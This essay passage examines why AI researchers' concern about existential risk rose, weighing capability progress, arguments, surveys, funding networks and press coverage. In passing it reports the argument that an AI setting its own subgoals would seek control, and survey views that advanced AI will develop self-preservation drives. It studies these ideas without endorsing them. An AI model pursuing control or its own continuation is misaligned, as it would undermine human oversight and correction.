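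Brown's conference report, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, gives Hinton's reasons. A large language model has far fewer connections than a brain, yet by his estimate it holds a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. Many copies of a model can also run at once and share whatever any of them learns, while people share knowledge much more slowly. Bengio, who also found this argument persuasive, puts human speech at 39 bits per second. At that rate, passing on a one-gigabyte file would take about six and a half years of nonstop talking.

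None of this reasoning was new in 2023. Bostrom had pointed out in 2014 that programs are easy to copy. Hinton's main worry was that a machine able to set its own subgoals would quickly find that gaining control helps with its other goals. Omohundro had made essentially the same argument in 2007. Progress seems to have made Hinton take seriously ideas that had been available for years.

People often misremember why they changed their minds. Bengio and Hinton are also famous examples partly because they did change, while LeCun saw the same systems and still put the risk at effectively zero. Bengio and Hinton changed their minds about six years after 2017, so their accounts show how progress can persuade a researcher but don't explain why others were already worried in 2015.

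### When worry and progress did not move together

The Oxford estimate of 2008 is the clearest evidence that people can worry without seeing rapid progress. Few of the participants seem to have worked on AI, and Selman remembered the early warnings as coming from outside the field. An argument about future machines may have been enough to worry philosophers and futurists, while researchers who saw every day how badly their programs worked may have needed to see better programs first.

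Progress has also occurred without increasing worry. Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 14 years earlier, but the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both.

Because this question takes HLMI for granted, thinking it more likely would not change an answer, but having less time to prepare could. Suppose a researcher thinks that HLMI has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe if it arrives before anyone knows how to control it, and is safe otherwise. If she gives a 25% chance that it will arrive too early, her answer is

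0.25 × 20% = 5%.

If faster progress raises that 25% to 50%, her answer should double to 10%. The unchanged median suggests that most researchers did not reason this way, or that something else reassured them, such as the growth of safety research.

The newer question is a better test because it does not assume high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The median answer did not change between 2022 and 2023, although the expected date of HLMI came 12 years closer. The median rose in 2024, but that may reflect only a few changed answers. So researchers' expectations about when HLMI will arrive have been at most loosely connected to their expectations about harm.

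### Did the arguments persuade people?

If arguments cause worry, people who know them should be more worried than people who don't. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. About 10% of those invited responded, and two thirds of the respondents were academics. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well.

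The experts who knew least about such ideas were the least worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

However, familiarity with instrumental convergence was only weakly correlated with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in that belief.

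About ten safety researchers among the respondents could also have produced most of it. Field had recruited most of them through a fellowship on AI risk. They know the vocabulary of AI safety, and their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics.

Suppose that familiarity made no difference at all among the safety researchers, or among everyone else. The size of the overall correlation would then be the product of two others. One is the correlation between being a safety researcher and rejecting the statement, which is about 0.42 on Field's figures. The other is between being a safety researcher and knowing the term. If that was 0.55, which is plausible, the result would be

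0.55 × 0.42 ≈ 0.23,

which is the whole of the reported correlation.

Even a strong correlation would not show whether knowledge of safety or worry came first, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, as Bengio did in 2023. People can also be familiar with an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents did not know the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

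Field also ran an experiment that avoids the problem of direction. A computer randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings by Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who forecast very rapid progress. The fourth was a Wired article on AI that did not mention extinction. Because the assignment was random, a clear difference between the groups afterwards would have been good evidence that the texts caused it. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

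Only 87 people got that far, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Reading for five minutes is also very different from spending weeks reading Bostrom's book.

At the Harvard event of March 2026, the audience heard the argument for longer. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for about 13 minutes on why superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then talked with him for 35 minutes and raised objections, and Soares also took questions from the audience. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them estimated the risk both before and after. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

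| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

AI did not improve during the hour, so progress can't explain the rise. But no comparison group heard a different talk, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him. Soares and Kestin also wrote up the results themselves. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. The second survey came straight after the event, so it can't show whether the change lasted. The fall among experts comes from just two people.

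Before the talk, attendees who knew more about the subject were no more worried than those who knew less, contrary to what Field found. This is probably because they had all chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The larger change among newcomers suggests that people respond most when they first hear the argument. If so, arguments may have influenced AI researchers most around 2014 and 2015, when many of them first encountered the subject through *Superintelligence* and the open letter.

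### Donors, organisers and newspapers

Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe four ways the AI safety community developed and spread its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasts, research papers, and prize competitions. A summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) adds that members form close networks, share jargon and rely heavily on trust and reputation, which creates a risk that they will all think alike.

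*Whose Safety?* (2026), a much more hostile account, describes overlapping sources of funding and a community that grew up mainly outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly argues that these researchers avoided academia's drawbacks by building their own institutions, but may have lost some of its strengths. The description of a community outside universities fits the years before 2015 best, because many of the grants made in 2015 went to university researchers.

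*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) instead gives the credit to AI researchers. It calls the Puerto Rico meeting a landmark and counts more than a dozen other sets of principles that followed those from Asilomar. It says that several thousand researchers signed the Asilomar Principles, which is probably too high, since the California resolution of 2023 counted 1,797. The two views are compatible, because people from outside AI research provided much of the money and organisation, and respected researchers lent their names.

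These studies explain how the ideas spread, but they can't show how many researchers would have become worried without the donors and meetings. Comparing public statements with anonymous answers is more useful. If the subject mainly became more respectable, researchers should have grown more willing to discuss extinction publicly without rating it more likely in anonymous answers.

The record fits fairly well with the idea that public statements changed more than private opinion. The strongest word for harm in a widely signed statement went from "pitfalls" in 2015 to "extinction" in 2023, while the median risk estimate in anonymous surveys was no higher in 2023 than in 2016. However, the signatories and survey respondents were different groups, and Hinton and Bengio say their private views changed too.

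Newspapers may also have helped make the subject familiar. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers read each paragraph and marked its tone and any specific hopes or fears. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, but the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s.

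Coverage rose steeply from late 2009, three years before AlexNet and about five years before the Future of Life Institute was founded, so neither can have started the rise. Fast and Horvitz call the cause unclear, but note that the rise followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about the AAAI panel, which Horvitz had convened. The panel wanted to reassure the public, but if the story contributed to the rise, the panel helped draw attention to the danger.

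Newspapers are a poor guide to why scientists worried. In 2009 the New York Times described a group of computer scientists as "impressed and alarmed by advances in artificial intelligence". But that summer, Horvitz and Selman reported that AI scientists openly expressed some disappointment with the pace of progress.

The figures for loss of control are also based on few cases. Workers found only 231 mentions in thirty years, and a mention counted if even one worker identified it. Fast and Horvitz checked the same rule on military uses of AI and found that about one label in five was wrong. However, they found a similar rise in Reddit posts between 2010 and 2015, which makes the trend more believable.

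*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites a study of newspaper headlines that found that coverage of AI increased and became more negative after the launch of ChatGPT.

### Did the surveys reach different people?

Opinion in a field can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, ten of whom are worried. If 100 newcomers join and 40 of them are worried, the share rises from 10% to

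(10 + 40) / 200 = 25%.

Something like this could have happened in machine learning. The median respondent in 2016 was six years into their career, so about half had started in 2010 or later and had no professional opinion from the time of the AAAI panel to revise. The survey also leaned towards newcomers. Respondents had started their doctorates an average of 8.6 years earlier, compared with 11.1 years for a sample of non-respondents.

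Survey results clearly depend on who answers. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people from the conferences gave an existential catastrophe about three times the probability that the other two groups did. But it is not clear that newcomers to machine learning were more worried than researchers who had been in the field longer. In 2016 seniority did not predict when researchers expected HLMI, though this is not direct evidence about their views on extinction. Even if newcomers were more worried, progress may have been an indirect cause, because the success of deep learning probably attracted many of them to the field.

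The best check is to question the same people twice. Zhang and colleagues did this in a small follow-up in 2019 and found no sign that rapid progress had made individual researchers expect HLMI sooner.

### What would separate the explanations?

The best way to test whether progress caused the concern would be to survey the same researchers every year with the same questions. The survey could also compare specialities. If progress causes worry, people who work on images should have become more worried soon after 2012, and people who work on language mostly after about 2020. If arguments cause it, the timing should depend on what people read and whom they met. Sorting the answers by the year each person entered the field would show how much of any change came from newcomers.

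A larger version of Field's experiment could measure the effect of arguments. Suppose 40% of researchers give extinction at least a 10% chance, and hearing the case for concern would raise this share to 50%. The experiment would need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experimenter should question participants again several months later, when any wish to please has faded.

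Researchers could test the influence of donors by comparing applicants who narrowly won grants in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition with those who narrowly missed, since the two groups were probably similar. If the winners did much more safety research over the next ten years, the money was probably the reason. But this would show only how grants affected people already interested enough to apply.

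It is too late to run yearly surveys for 2007 to 2017, but historians could compare what individual researchers wrote before and after they saw AlexNet, read Bostrom or attended the Puerto Rico conference. Old talks, emails and grant applications would be more reliable than memories, because they date from before researchers knew how the technology would develop.
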